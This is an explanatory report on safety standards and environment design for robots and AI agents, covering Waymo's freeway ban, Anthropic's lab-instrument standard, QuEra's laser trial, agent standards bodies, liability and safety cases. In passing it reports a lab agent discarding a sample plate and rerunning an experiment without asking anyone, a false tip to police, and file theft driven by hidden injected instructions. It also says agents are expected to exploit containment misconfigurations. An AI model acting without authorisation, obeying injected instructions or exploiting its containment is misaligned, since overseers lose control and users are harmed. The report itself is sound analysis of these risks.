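The evidence on injuries is mixed. The investigative newsroom Reveal obtained Amazon's internal records for 150 warehouses and reported in 2020 that serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. Workers no longer had to walk between shelves, but Amazon expected them to pick as many as 400 items an hour instead of about 100. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation, and later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries than its other sites.

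Both accounts may be partly right. Burtch, Greenwood and colleagues, in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots reduced severe injuries at Amazon's warehouses by about 40% and increased less severe ones by about 77%, probably because workers climb and lift less but repeat the same movements faster. None of these comparisons is an experiment, because Amazon chose which warehouses to automate. Still, they suggest that the closed floor keeps robots from running into people but doesn't limit how fast the robots deliver shelves to the workers at the edge.

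Hazards can spread beyond a floor that is closed to people. The British grocer Ocado runs its robots on a raised grid where nobody walks. In 2019 a fire that began at a robot charging point destroyed its warehouse in Andover, and in 2021 three robots collided at its Erith warehouse and started another fire.

### An automated highway in San Diego

In 1991 Congress asked the Department of Transportation to develop an automated highway and have a first road or test track working by 1997. A consortium that included General Motors and California's transport department demonstrated the results in August 1997, on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes near San Diego. Eight Buicks drove themselves in a line called a platoon, about 6.5 metres apart, at about 60 miles per hour. Magnets buried every 1.2 metres marked the lane, and the cars exchanged data by radio so they could brake together.

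The main attraction was that each lane could carry more cars. Suppose cars 5 metres long travel in platoons of eight, with 6.5 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons. Each platoon then takes up 8 × 5 + 7 × 6.5 + 60 = 145.5 metres of road, or about 18 metres per car. At 60 miles per hour, one lane would carry about 5,300 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 in ordinary traffic.

The demonstration worked, but the department withdrew its support soon after. Its budget was tight and it wanted safety improvements that ordinary cars could use within a few years, so it turned to driver-assistance research. The plan also had the same weakness as the fire hydrant standard. Few people would pay for a car that followed magnets until roads had them, and no state would want to reserve a lane for such cars until many people owned one. Magnets did later guide buses in Eugene, Oregon, where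 one transit agency could equip both the route and the vehicles.

At the same event, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University showed vehicles that used cameras to follow ordinary lane markings. Most later developers of driverless cars took that approach because they could start without waiting for anyone to rebuild the roads.

### China's connected roads

China has returned to the idea of equipping the road, and its government can order cities to take part. Cameras and radar at a junction can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, and a roadside unit sends the pedestrian's position to approaching cars by radio. In July 2024 the government chose 20 cities and groups of cities to run pilots until 2026. Beijing alone planned to spend 9.94 billion yuan on a project covering about 6,050 junctions, or roughly 1.6 million yuan per junction.

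The results announced in the first year were mostly counts of equipment, such as about 8,700 roadside units nationwide. They do not show whether the equipment prevented crashes. In 2024 few cars had the receivers needed to use it, and the leading Chinese carmakers were selling driver-assistance systems that worked without it.

Carmakers have a good reason not to depend on signals from roadside units: a car that needs them becomes dangerous wherever a unit has failed or nobody has installed one. The manufacturer therefore has to make the car safe without the signal. Roadside units can then only add to that safety, and a city has to decide whether the addition is worth the money. A fair test would equip a randomly chosen half of a city's most dangerous junctions, then compare crashes involving cars with receivers at the equipped and unequipped junctions.

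### Choosing the roads instead of changing them

Waymo leaves the roads as they are and limits where its self-driving cars go. These limits are part of the cars' operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a developer intends an automated vehicle to drive. Waymo's cars stay inside areas that the company has mapped in detail, and it can add or remove a type of road. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas.

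Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles within those limits up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The 82% figure depends on which human crashes count as comparable. In the method that Waymo's researchers published in 2025, the human figures come from police-reported crashes in the same cities. The researchers adjust them for the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive, since busy streets have more crashes. They also add an estimate of the injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which federal researchers put at about 32% of all injury crashes. If the 2026 figure includes that last adjustment, leaving it out would reduce the 82% to about 74%, which is still a large advantage.

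Outside checks have found similar results, though the best known is only partly independent because Waymo employees were among its authors. In that study, the insurer Swiss Re compared claims across 25.3 million miles and found two bodily injury claims against Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 26. Claims measure something slightly different from crashes, because people claim mainly when they think the other party was at fault.

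Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only just driven that far, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

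### When the road changed

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

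The order is compatible with the 82% figure because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still fail repeatedly in one situation. Waymo's failures were concentrated in this way, so the state could address them by removing freeways from the cars' environment while still allowing city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that the company will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists.

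The incidents also show that some limits on an operational design domain are hard to enforce. A car can easily obey a ban on freeways by comparing its position with a map, but crews move cones overnight, so it has to recognise a construction zone before it can obey a ban on entering one. If its perception fails, it may enter the zone without detecting that it has left its permitted conditions. A warehouse company has less of this problem because it knows when part of its floor is closed.

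Road agencies could help by standardising information about closures. The US Department of Transportation already sponsors a common data format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. But the data will be wrong if crews don't keep them up to date, so cars would still need to recognise cones that aren't in them.

A sudden change can also affect every car at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Cars stood waiting in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. A stationary car at a busy junction obstructs everyone else, including ambulances, whereas a train can usually stop safely on its own track.

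### A standard for laboratory instruments

Laboratory staff control their surroundings far better than a taxi company does, but their instruments come from many manufacturers, each with its own software. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) gives AI agents one way to operate these instruments. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre, and opened it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026.

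Each instrument gets a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. All MHS drivers accept the same basic commands. A read command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a write command sets one. Staff add notes in ordinary language about things that may not be clear from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a description of what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. An agent can send commands through MCP, a command line or a program it has written.

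Suppose a heating block's description allows temperatures from 4 to 95°C. If the agent asks for 150°C, the driver rejects the request, whatever the agent's reason. This should be much more dependable than an instruction. In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, a small test with a cheap laser and a power supply, safety instructions in the prompt were ineffective when they contained no specific numbers.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested the protections by creating six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the first trials by the software company noze. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that missed one fault in three would still have about a 9% chance of blocking all six.

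The declared limits also have to be accurate and complete, which the standard cannot guarantee, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out. If someone fills the heating block with tubes that soften at 80°C and does not update the description, the driver will still allow 95°C.

Even a correct limit protects the equipment rather than the experiment. In another Carnegie Mellon trial, an agent measured how a dye responded to dilution and judged the result unusable. It discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again without asking anyone. The researchers had designed the trial to allow this, and an expert would probably have done the same. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay about the trials, notes that the published account doesn't explain who decided what the agent could do on its own. If the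 sample had been rare tissue instead of dye, the agent could have ruined the study while keeping every instrument within its limits. Some read commands carry the same risk, because a microscope exposes a specimen to light each time it takes a picture.

### Foam that looked like a software bug

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a routine measurement of protein concentration with a robot arm, a plate reader and a liquid handler (a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid). Protein solutions are viscous and form bubbles, which interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's level. When this caused an error, Claude treated it as a software problem and tried again in the same well with different settings, but each attempt stirred the liquid and made more foam.

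Researchers had to explain to the agent that the cause was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. The agent followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the researchers saved the lesson as reusable instructions.

The interface had worked correctly, since the device reported an error, the agent sent permitted commands and the machine carried them out. Retrying is often a sensible response to a software error, so an agent that has learned mainly from text and code may well try it first. The standard could help by describing the error better, for instance by noting that this code usually means bubbles. But somebody has to know that in advance, and much of what laboratory staff know about their machines is the kind of knowledge Polanyi thought people could not fully state.

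### The laser trial

QuEra builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers, and each laser must stay locked to an extremely precise frequency. Heat, vibration or a passing visitor can break the lock, and the computer then stops until someone restores it. The laser can also settle at a wrong frequency and still appear locked. Experts usually need 5 to 10 minutes to fix this, and they have sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

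QuEra gave the problem to Claude on a separate test system worth about $700,000. One copy of Claude proposed an improvement, another wrote it into a recovery script, a third ran the script on the laser and a fourth read the results. This loop ran hundreds of times overnight. QuEra then tested the finished script without the agent, in 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. *Holding the Light* (QuEra, 2026) reports that the script restored the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%.

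| Method | Success rate | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Not published | 5 to 10 minutes |
| QuEra's earlier script | 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Claude's script | 99.3% | 0.9 to 14 seconds |

The 58% success rate for the earlier script comes from noze's review, and QuEra's own announcements don't give one. QuEra (2026) reports that four specialists took two to three weeks to write that script, while noze reports that it took several months. The improvement in reliability is large on either account, but the saving in labour is uncertain.

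Five failures in 700 would normally suggest a true failure rate between about 0.2% and 1.7%, but that range assumes independent failures, and QuEra traces all five to one condition of the test equipment. The script correctly reported all five failures, which matters because a false report of success could spoil a long calculation. During the trial the laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own, and the system recovered every time. These recoveries are better evidence about real faults, but 43 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

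QuEra's staff set the scope and reviewed each step. Its laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. Claude sometimes stopped before slightly risky actions and waited overnight for approval from people who had gone home.

### Why a fixed script is more predictable

MHS kept the agent's experiments within limits, but the consistent results came from a script that runs without the agent. The script selects from the commands the interface allows and sets the order and conditions in which the machine receives them. The same readings always lead to the same commands, so a failure is much easier to reproduce and correct.

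A script of this kind also avoids several problems that standard interfaces don't solve. It reads numbers from instruments rather than text from strangers, so nobody can hide a prompt injection in its input. The script doesn't change when Anthropic releases a new model, and QuEra's 700 trials remain valid as long as the laser and its surroundings stay much the same. QuEra's engineers can also read the whole program before using it, whereas they couldn't check an agent's future decisions that way.

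The agent's inconsistency does less harm during development. If nine versions of a script fail on the test system and the tenth works, QuEra can keep the tenth. Pass@k is then the right measure of the agent, whereas an agent that operated the laser every day would need a high pass^k.

Luebbert describes a test in which several agents retrieved virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the agents could use a deterministic retrieval tool.

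A fixed script can also fail in conditions it wasn't designed or tested for. Ariane 5's deterministic alignment program failed because engineers had moved it from a rocket that flew differently. QuEra's script may likewise fail on a kind of fault that never occurred on the test system. Automata, which sells laboratory automation, calls Claude only when something departs from the planned run, such as a plate in the wrong slot. Automata's software then checks the proposed remedy and replans the run. This keeps ordinary work consistent, but it uses the agent in the situations developers have tested least, which is when the limits in the drivers matter most.

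Some work is also hard to turn into a script. QuEra still uses the agent to tune the laser, which involves searching combinations of twelve settings. After this tuning, the laser lock did not drop once in a 19-hour test, compared with about 30 drops expected at the earlier rate of 1.6 an hour. Recovering a lost lock suits a script better because the problem recurs and readings from a few instruments describe it fully. Similarly, an online shop could have an agent write fixed rules for late parcels, but probably not for every complaint a customer might send.

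### Did laboratories already have a standard?

Laboratories standardised their surroundings long before MHS. The plastic plates that hold rows of small samples have a standard footprint of 127.76 by 85.48 mm, so one maker's robot can load them into another maker's reader. Like the gauges in a gun factory, the standard sets dimensions that anyone can measure.

SiLA 2 is the most mature open standard for sending commands to laboratory instruments. It lets a program find the instruments on a network, list each one's commands and the data they require, and follow a long operation as it runs. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) criticises SiLA 2 for having no way to state an instrument's physical safety limits or to reserve the instrument for one user, and for assuming that the controlling program knows exactly which command to send. The paper makes similar criticisms of OPC UA LADS, an industrial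 standard extended to laboratory devices.

Zhu and colleagues are proposing a rival to all of these, so they have an interest in finding gaps in them. Their design goes further than MHS appears to in one respect. It sorts actions into four levels of danger, and a person's approval of a hazardous action applies only to that task and those exact settings. An agent with permission to heat a sample to 60°C could not use that permission to heat it to 90°C. Nobody has yet tested the design in a laboratory.

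MHS's main addition to SiLA 2 is a description, including the limits, that a language model can read. It is hard to judge how well this works in general, because Anthropic had not published the specification when noze checked at the end of August, and manufacturers had no test to show that their drivers complied. A trial that gave the same agent the same instruments through SiLA 2 and through MHS, and counted blocked and unblocked mistakes, would be better evidence than the current demonstrations.

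The laser trial also weakens the objection that SiLA 2 assumes a predictable program, because a finished recovery script is one: its commands are specified in advance. A laboratory could therefore let an agent explore through MHS on a test system, with its limits in force, then run the resulting script through the standard the laboratory already uses. It would still want limits in the device itself, in case the script contains an unnoticed mistake.

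## Who sets the standards for agents, and what makes people follow them?

No law requires a laboratory to use the Model Hardware Standard, and most other rules for agents' environments are voluntary too. Industry groups and governments had published many such rules by late 2026, but companies seem to adopt rules that connect products much faster than rules that restrict agents.

### What each body has published

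The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects, including MCP. By October 2026 it had ten (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Most of them make products interchangeable. Open Responses, for example, gives different companies' models a common request format. OpenEnv gives training environments a common interface, so developers could try several agents in the same one. Developers still have to cut the environment off from the internet themselves, because a common interface doesn't do that.

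NIST, the US standards agency, started its own programme in February 2026. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines and leaves the standards to industry. Its stated aims include secure agents, but also wide adoption and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

NIST has concentrated on identity, meaning how a system can tell which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Its project began with a list of questions for industry, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out that the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Those are probably the agents an online shop would most like to identify.

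NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. A shop's records then can't show whether an employee or an agent approved a refund. The paper recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, and credentials that grant limited access and expire quickly. Much of the technology for this already exists.

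In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers incidents during training and evaluation. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term US agencies adopted after an executive order that month, which also covers ordinary AI systems. The guidance advises companies to give agents the least access they need, use infrastructure only once, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway. It also advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to check and strengthen containment after an incident before restarting.

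The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Claude's false tip to a police department would probably count, but the theft of a Cowork user's files would not, because an attacker's hidden instructions directed it. A company that counted only control incidents would miss much of the harm that a better environment could prevent.

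Nvidia, the chip company, launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) describes controls outside the agent's environment, where the agent cannot change them. NVIDIA (2026) presents the platform as a reference design that combines software with hardware monitoring. The design could provide the independent protection that the Therac-25 lacked, but only if the hardware still works when an attacker controls the software.

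Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before they deploy it, and to decide which people are responsible for what it does.

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory rules. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards for meeting them. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The Act doesn't mention agents by name, and the shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The standards are also late, which is partly why the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main high-risk duties, then due in August 2026.

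| Rules | Binding? | Can anyone test conformity? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation's projects | No | Yes, for message formats | Interoperability, with some security rules |
| NIST's identity work | No | Only against the existing standards it recommends | Security and interoperability |
| Joint US guidance | No | Partly, since it asks for some limits only "where possible" | Safety in training and evaluation |
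| Nvidia's platform | No | Buyers can try to get past its controls | Safety |
| Singapore's framework | No, but existing law still applies | Partly, since much of it depends on judgement | Safety and accountability |
| European standards | The Act is binding, but companies may meet it in other ways | Yes, this is their purpose | Safety in high-risk uses |

### The case for shared infrastructure

A company can train and restrict its own agent, but not the other agents that its agent will meet. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that society therefore needs shared systems outside the agents, much as the web needs HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. They want these systems to attribute actions to those responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

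Suppose an unknown agent books 200 hotel rooms and never pays. If the agent's identity were bound to a person or company, the hotel could find out whom to bill. An intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only after a complaint, which would protect the privacy of everyone else. The hotel could also ask for a certificate before accepting a booking, such as one showing that the agent has a spending limit.

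Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, ways to reverse an agent's actions. Banks already do this when they cancel fraudulent card payments. Rollbacks would extend the protection of branching to some actions that affect the outside world, such as a payment that a bank holds for an agreed waiting period. However, a buyer who regrets an ordinary purchase might blame the agent to get the money back. Someone has to decide such disputes, and they will need records of what the agent did and who authorised it.

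The infrastructure would mostly be useful after something has gone wrong, since knowing whose agent was involved doesn't improve the agent's next decision. Its main effect on safety may be indirect, because people who expect to be held liable for their agents' mistakes have a reason to restrict them.

### Why companies adopt connections before restrictions

Nobody has to force a company to adopt MCP, because the company gets most of the benefit itself, and adoption becomes more worthwhile as more applications support the protocol.

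The incentives are different for a restriction, because much of the harm it prevents may fall on people outside the company that adopts it. Suppose a stricter sandbox would cost the online shop $10,000 a year in extra work and failed tasks. It would prevent an average of $30,000 a year in harm, $6,000 of it to the shop and $24,000 to customers and strangers. The sandbox is clearly worth having overall, but the shop would lose $4,000 a year on average by adopting it, so it will probably decline without outside pressure.

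MCP fits this pattern, since it spread quickly while authorisation stayed optional and many public servers still require no login. This is only weak evidence, because many of those servers are demonstrations. American railroads followed a similar pattern before the Safety Appliance Act, agreeing on a track gauge years before most of their cars had automatic couplers.

Some restrictions do give users a reason to want them apart from safety. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, spared users most permission prompts. NIST's post makes a related point, that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. Making a restriction convenient may therefore achieve more than making it slightly stronger. But this doesn't help with restrictions that are inconvenient by nature, such as a delay before a payment leaves the bank.

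### Liability, insurance and customer demand

Liability can change the shop's calculation. If the shop had to compensate everyone its agent harmed, the sandbox would save it up to $30,000 a year. In practice, victims can't always find out whose agent was responsible. If they recover a share *q* of their losses, the sandbox saves the shop

$6,000 + *q* × $24,000

This exceeds the $10,000 cost when *q* is above one-sixth. Liability can therefore work even when most victims recover nothing, but not when agents are almost untraceable, so identity standards and liability law support each other.

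Companies can already be held legally responsible for what their AI systems tell people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. One payment of that size gives a company little reason to spend money on engineering, but thousands of similar claims would be a serious expense.

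From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply a new product liability directive that covers software. Injured people must show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was negligent. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer could not use it if an agent wrongly denied them a refund.

Insurers can turn a rare loss into a yearly cost that managers notice. They might charge less for an agent with a tested spending cap. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard. Other insurers have moved away from the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company without cover has more reason to be careful,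 but no insurer inspects or advises it. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and they have few for agents. The history of boilers suggests that voluntary insurance tends to attract owners who are already careful.

Customers are the third source of pressure. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations by October, and its director says they are asking how agents prove their identity and who is accountable for what agents do. The foundation promotes its own standards, so we can't infer from this how many customers would refuse to buy an agent without good answers to those questions.

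Banks provide better evidence because their supervisors can ask the same questions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, published a framework in autumn 2026 for examining how banks use AI. OCC (2026) covers the actions an agent may take, testing, audits and the risks from outside suppliers. It advises examiners to judge an agent by the possible consequences of its actions rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

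The framework gives examiners points to consider rather than new rules, but a bank that expects examiners to ask about them will probably put the same questions to its suppliers. A software company may then have to document its sandbox even though the supervisor has never contacted it. This pressure will be weaker where no supervisor asks such questions, and few people who install an agent at home can judge how well it is isolated.

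American railroads' response to the 1908 liability law gives some reason to expect this kind of pressure to work. Liability also gives a company some freedom in how it reduces harm. But courts act after the damage, and a small company can go bankrupt before paying. A binding requirement to restrict the agent in advance is more useful for harms larger than a company could pay for.

### Stating the limits in a safety case

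An examiner or insurer needs something more specific than "our agent is safe". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The claim applies only to a stated context of operation.

The online shop could claim that its agent will never pay out more than $1,000 an hour in refunds. The argument is that every refund passes through an endpoint that enforces the cap, and the evidence is the endpoint's code and test results. The shop could also claim that the agent pays the wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, using thousands of simulated conversations as evidence. Each claim depends on conditions that an auditor can check:

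| Condition | Claim that needs it | What an auditor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds leave only through the capped endpoint | $1,000 cap | Search the agent's files for other credentials and try to pay by another route |
| The cap applies to the whole shop | $1,000 cap | Run ten copies of the agent at once and add up the payments |
| The endpoint's code is the tested version | Both | Compare the two versions |
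| The model and its instructions are the tested ones | Error rate | Check the supplier's update records and repeat the tests after a change |
| Real requests resemble the simulated ones | Error rate | Compare a sample of recent conversations with the tests |

The shop controls everything the first claim depends on. The second claim is more fragile because, as Lee and colleagues note, a supplier may update its model without giving the customer any control over the change or even notice of it. The shop could ask for a contract that fixes the model version, or it could treat the error rate as unknown after each update until it has repeated the tests. The shop should also say what happens when a condition fails. For instance, if the endpoint stops enforcing its cap, all refunds could wait for a member of staff.

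Lee and colleagues envisage a government body or accredited outside firm checking that a safety case is complete and consistent, that its evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. The last check matters most for an agent's environment. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run relied on the agent having no access to the live internet, and an auditor who only read the argument might well have accepted it. A better audit would have attacked the network filters from inside the environment. The joint US guidance recommends that both people and AI systems carry out such tests before companies rely on their controls. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may not test very hard, so a supervisor or insurer should have a say in the choice.

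### Dominant companies and early standards

The companies that sell agents also write most of the standards. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the foundation's eight top-tier members. The foundation's board chair, Nalley, works at Amazon Web Services (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Many of its projects began as one company's design. Open Responses is based on OpenAI's API, and the lead maintainer of MCP works at Anthropic.

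This has advantages, because these companies know how agents fail, and a standard they already use is unlikely to be ignored. Publishing a design also lets rivals build compatible products, which Geer and colleagues wanted Microsoft to allow. The most likely harm is that expensive safety requirements stay optional, because the members who would have to pay for them help to write the rules. Banks and other large customers have also joined the foundation, and they may push to make those requirements mandatory. If the hardware monitoring in Nvidia's platform works fully only on Nvidia's chips, a company that relies on it will also find it harder to change suppliers. Running the same tests on a rival's chips would show whether the monitoring is limited in this way.

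Standards can also come too early. MCP's maintainers removed its sessions less than two years after the protocol appeared, and are now phasing out automatic client registration. If a law had made the first version compulsory, companies might still have to support both features. Waiting has drawbacks too. Baltimore's hydrants became harder to replace each year as the city installed more of them.

Legislators can avoid some of this problem by specifying a result instead of a design, as Congress did with railroad couplers. According to the NIST post, anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, but newer methods tie the token to its rightful holder. A rule could require that a stolen token be useless to the thief, and companies could then switch to a better method when one appeared.

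Incident reports can become standard even earlier because they don't depend on which protocols stay in use. NIST, NSA and CISA have defined incidents and near-misses but left a common severity score for future work. With a shared score, insurers could begin collecting the loss records they lack, and companies could see which restrictions prevented the most harm.

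## Does the strategy weaken as agents become more capable?

MCP spread without any law because it made agents more useful to the companies that adopted it. That motive could fade as agents become more capable. A warehouse robot that navigates by barcodes is useless on a floor without them, so its buyer has to prepare the floor. But an agent that can read a screen and use a mouse works with the software a company already has, so the company has less reason to adapt that software for agents.

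### Agents that can use what people use

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this argument when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI had been held back by people "very painstakingly building these connections" to tools that employees could already use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate ordinary computer applications, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

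Screens also let agents use software that has no API. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions older systems in finance and healthcare, and cites a 2018 estimate that people do 60–80% of company workflows through graphical interfaces. The share may be lower now, but an agent confined to APIs would still be unable to do a lot of work.

Robots are improving in the same way. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general language models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

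Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk to a goal without disturbing a package. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of these four tasks, but in only 21 of 60 episodes of the other six. Humanoids are still far less dependable at loading a dishwasher than the dishwasher is at washing dishes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts.

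Progress on real robots has been fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra had completed 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. General language models now hold the top two places in the index kept by the evaluation company behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, though they are slow and expensive to run.

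### Why specialised machines may still pay

Langlois argued in 2002, on grounds of cost, that people would keep building narrow machines even if general ones became possible. Adam Smith described ten workers who together made about 48,000 pins a day. By 1980, one person minding 24 machines could make about 6 million a day. Those machines could only make pins, and their owners had no reason to want them to do anything else.

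The same reasoning applies to computing time. A general agent might handle both routine refunds and strange complaints better than simple software, but its advantage is probably much larger on the complaints. A company that pays for every minute of the agent's work should leave the routine refunds to the software.

Suppose an agent that uses the screen costs the online shop 50 cents per refund, while a request through an API costs almost nothing. An API that costs $5,000 to build then pays for itself after 10,000 refunds. If better models reduce the cost of using the screen to 5 cents, the break-even point rises to 100,000 refunds, and a small shop may not build the API. But agents also write software, so the API might now cost only $500, which would lower the break-even point to 10,000 again. It is therefore unclear whether fewer companies will build APIs as AI improves. Rare tasks are the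 most likely to go without one, and they are also the tasks that developers have tested least.

Some of the delay in using a screen comes from the computer rather than the model. Hu and colleagues estimate that a desktop environment used for training takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to draw and capture each screen. A better model can take fewer steps, but each step still includes this delay.

Several researchers therefore want interfaces built for agents. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) defines these as having structured inputs, explicit meanings and deterministic execution, which means that the same request in the same state has the same effect. Lù and colleagues point out that neither existing option was designed for agents, since web pages serve human visitors and APIs serve developers. *Building the Web for Agents* proposes VOIX, a framework in which a website declares what an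 agent can do there, so the agent doesn't have to work it out from the layout.

Hu and colleagues want standards for three things:

- descriptions of screens that tell an agent what each element does and what limits apply;
- reports of what an action changed, including its side effects;
- sandboxes with stated permissions, logs, ways to undo actions and ways for a person to take over.

The reports and sandboxes would be useful even if agents could use screens perfectly, because that skill doesn't give the owner a log or a way to reverse a mistake. But much of that benefit concerns safety, so companies have less reason to pay for it than for speed. Langlois's argument doesn't remove this difference, because the cheapest refund interface to build might have no spending cap.

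Current agents still need some help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The commercial motive to simplify an agent's surroundings has weakened but not disappeared.

### What a short list of actions gives up

A restricted agent is also less useful, and the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby gave a general reason in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns a regulator, which is anything that tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. If each disturbance needs its own response, the regulator must have at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, and provided that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances,

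number of different outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

Suppose the online shop receives six kinds of complaint, each with its own remedy:

| Complaint | Remedy | Share of complaints | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | Refund the delivery charge | 40% | 40% |
| Damaged item | Send a replacement | 25% | 65% |
| Wrong item | Arrange an exchange | 15% | 80% |
| Charged twice | Reverse one payment | 10% | 90% |
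| Wrong address | Redirect the parcel | 7% | 97% |
| Product injured someone | Stop all sales of it | 3% | 100% |

An agent limited to the first two remedies has two responses to six kinds of complaint, so there must be at least three different outcomes, only one of which is a satisfied customer. It can settle only two of the six kinds, but these make up 65% of all complaints, so the restriction leaves fewer complaints unsettled than the law might suggest. Each further remedy settles fewer additional complaints than the one before. The last adds only 3%, and an agent that used it wrongly could stop the shop from selling a perfectly good product.

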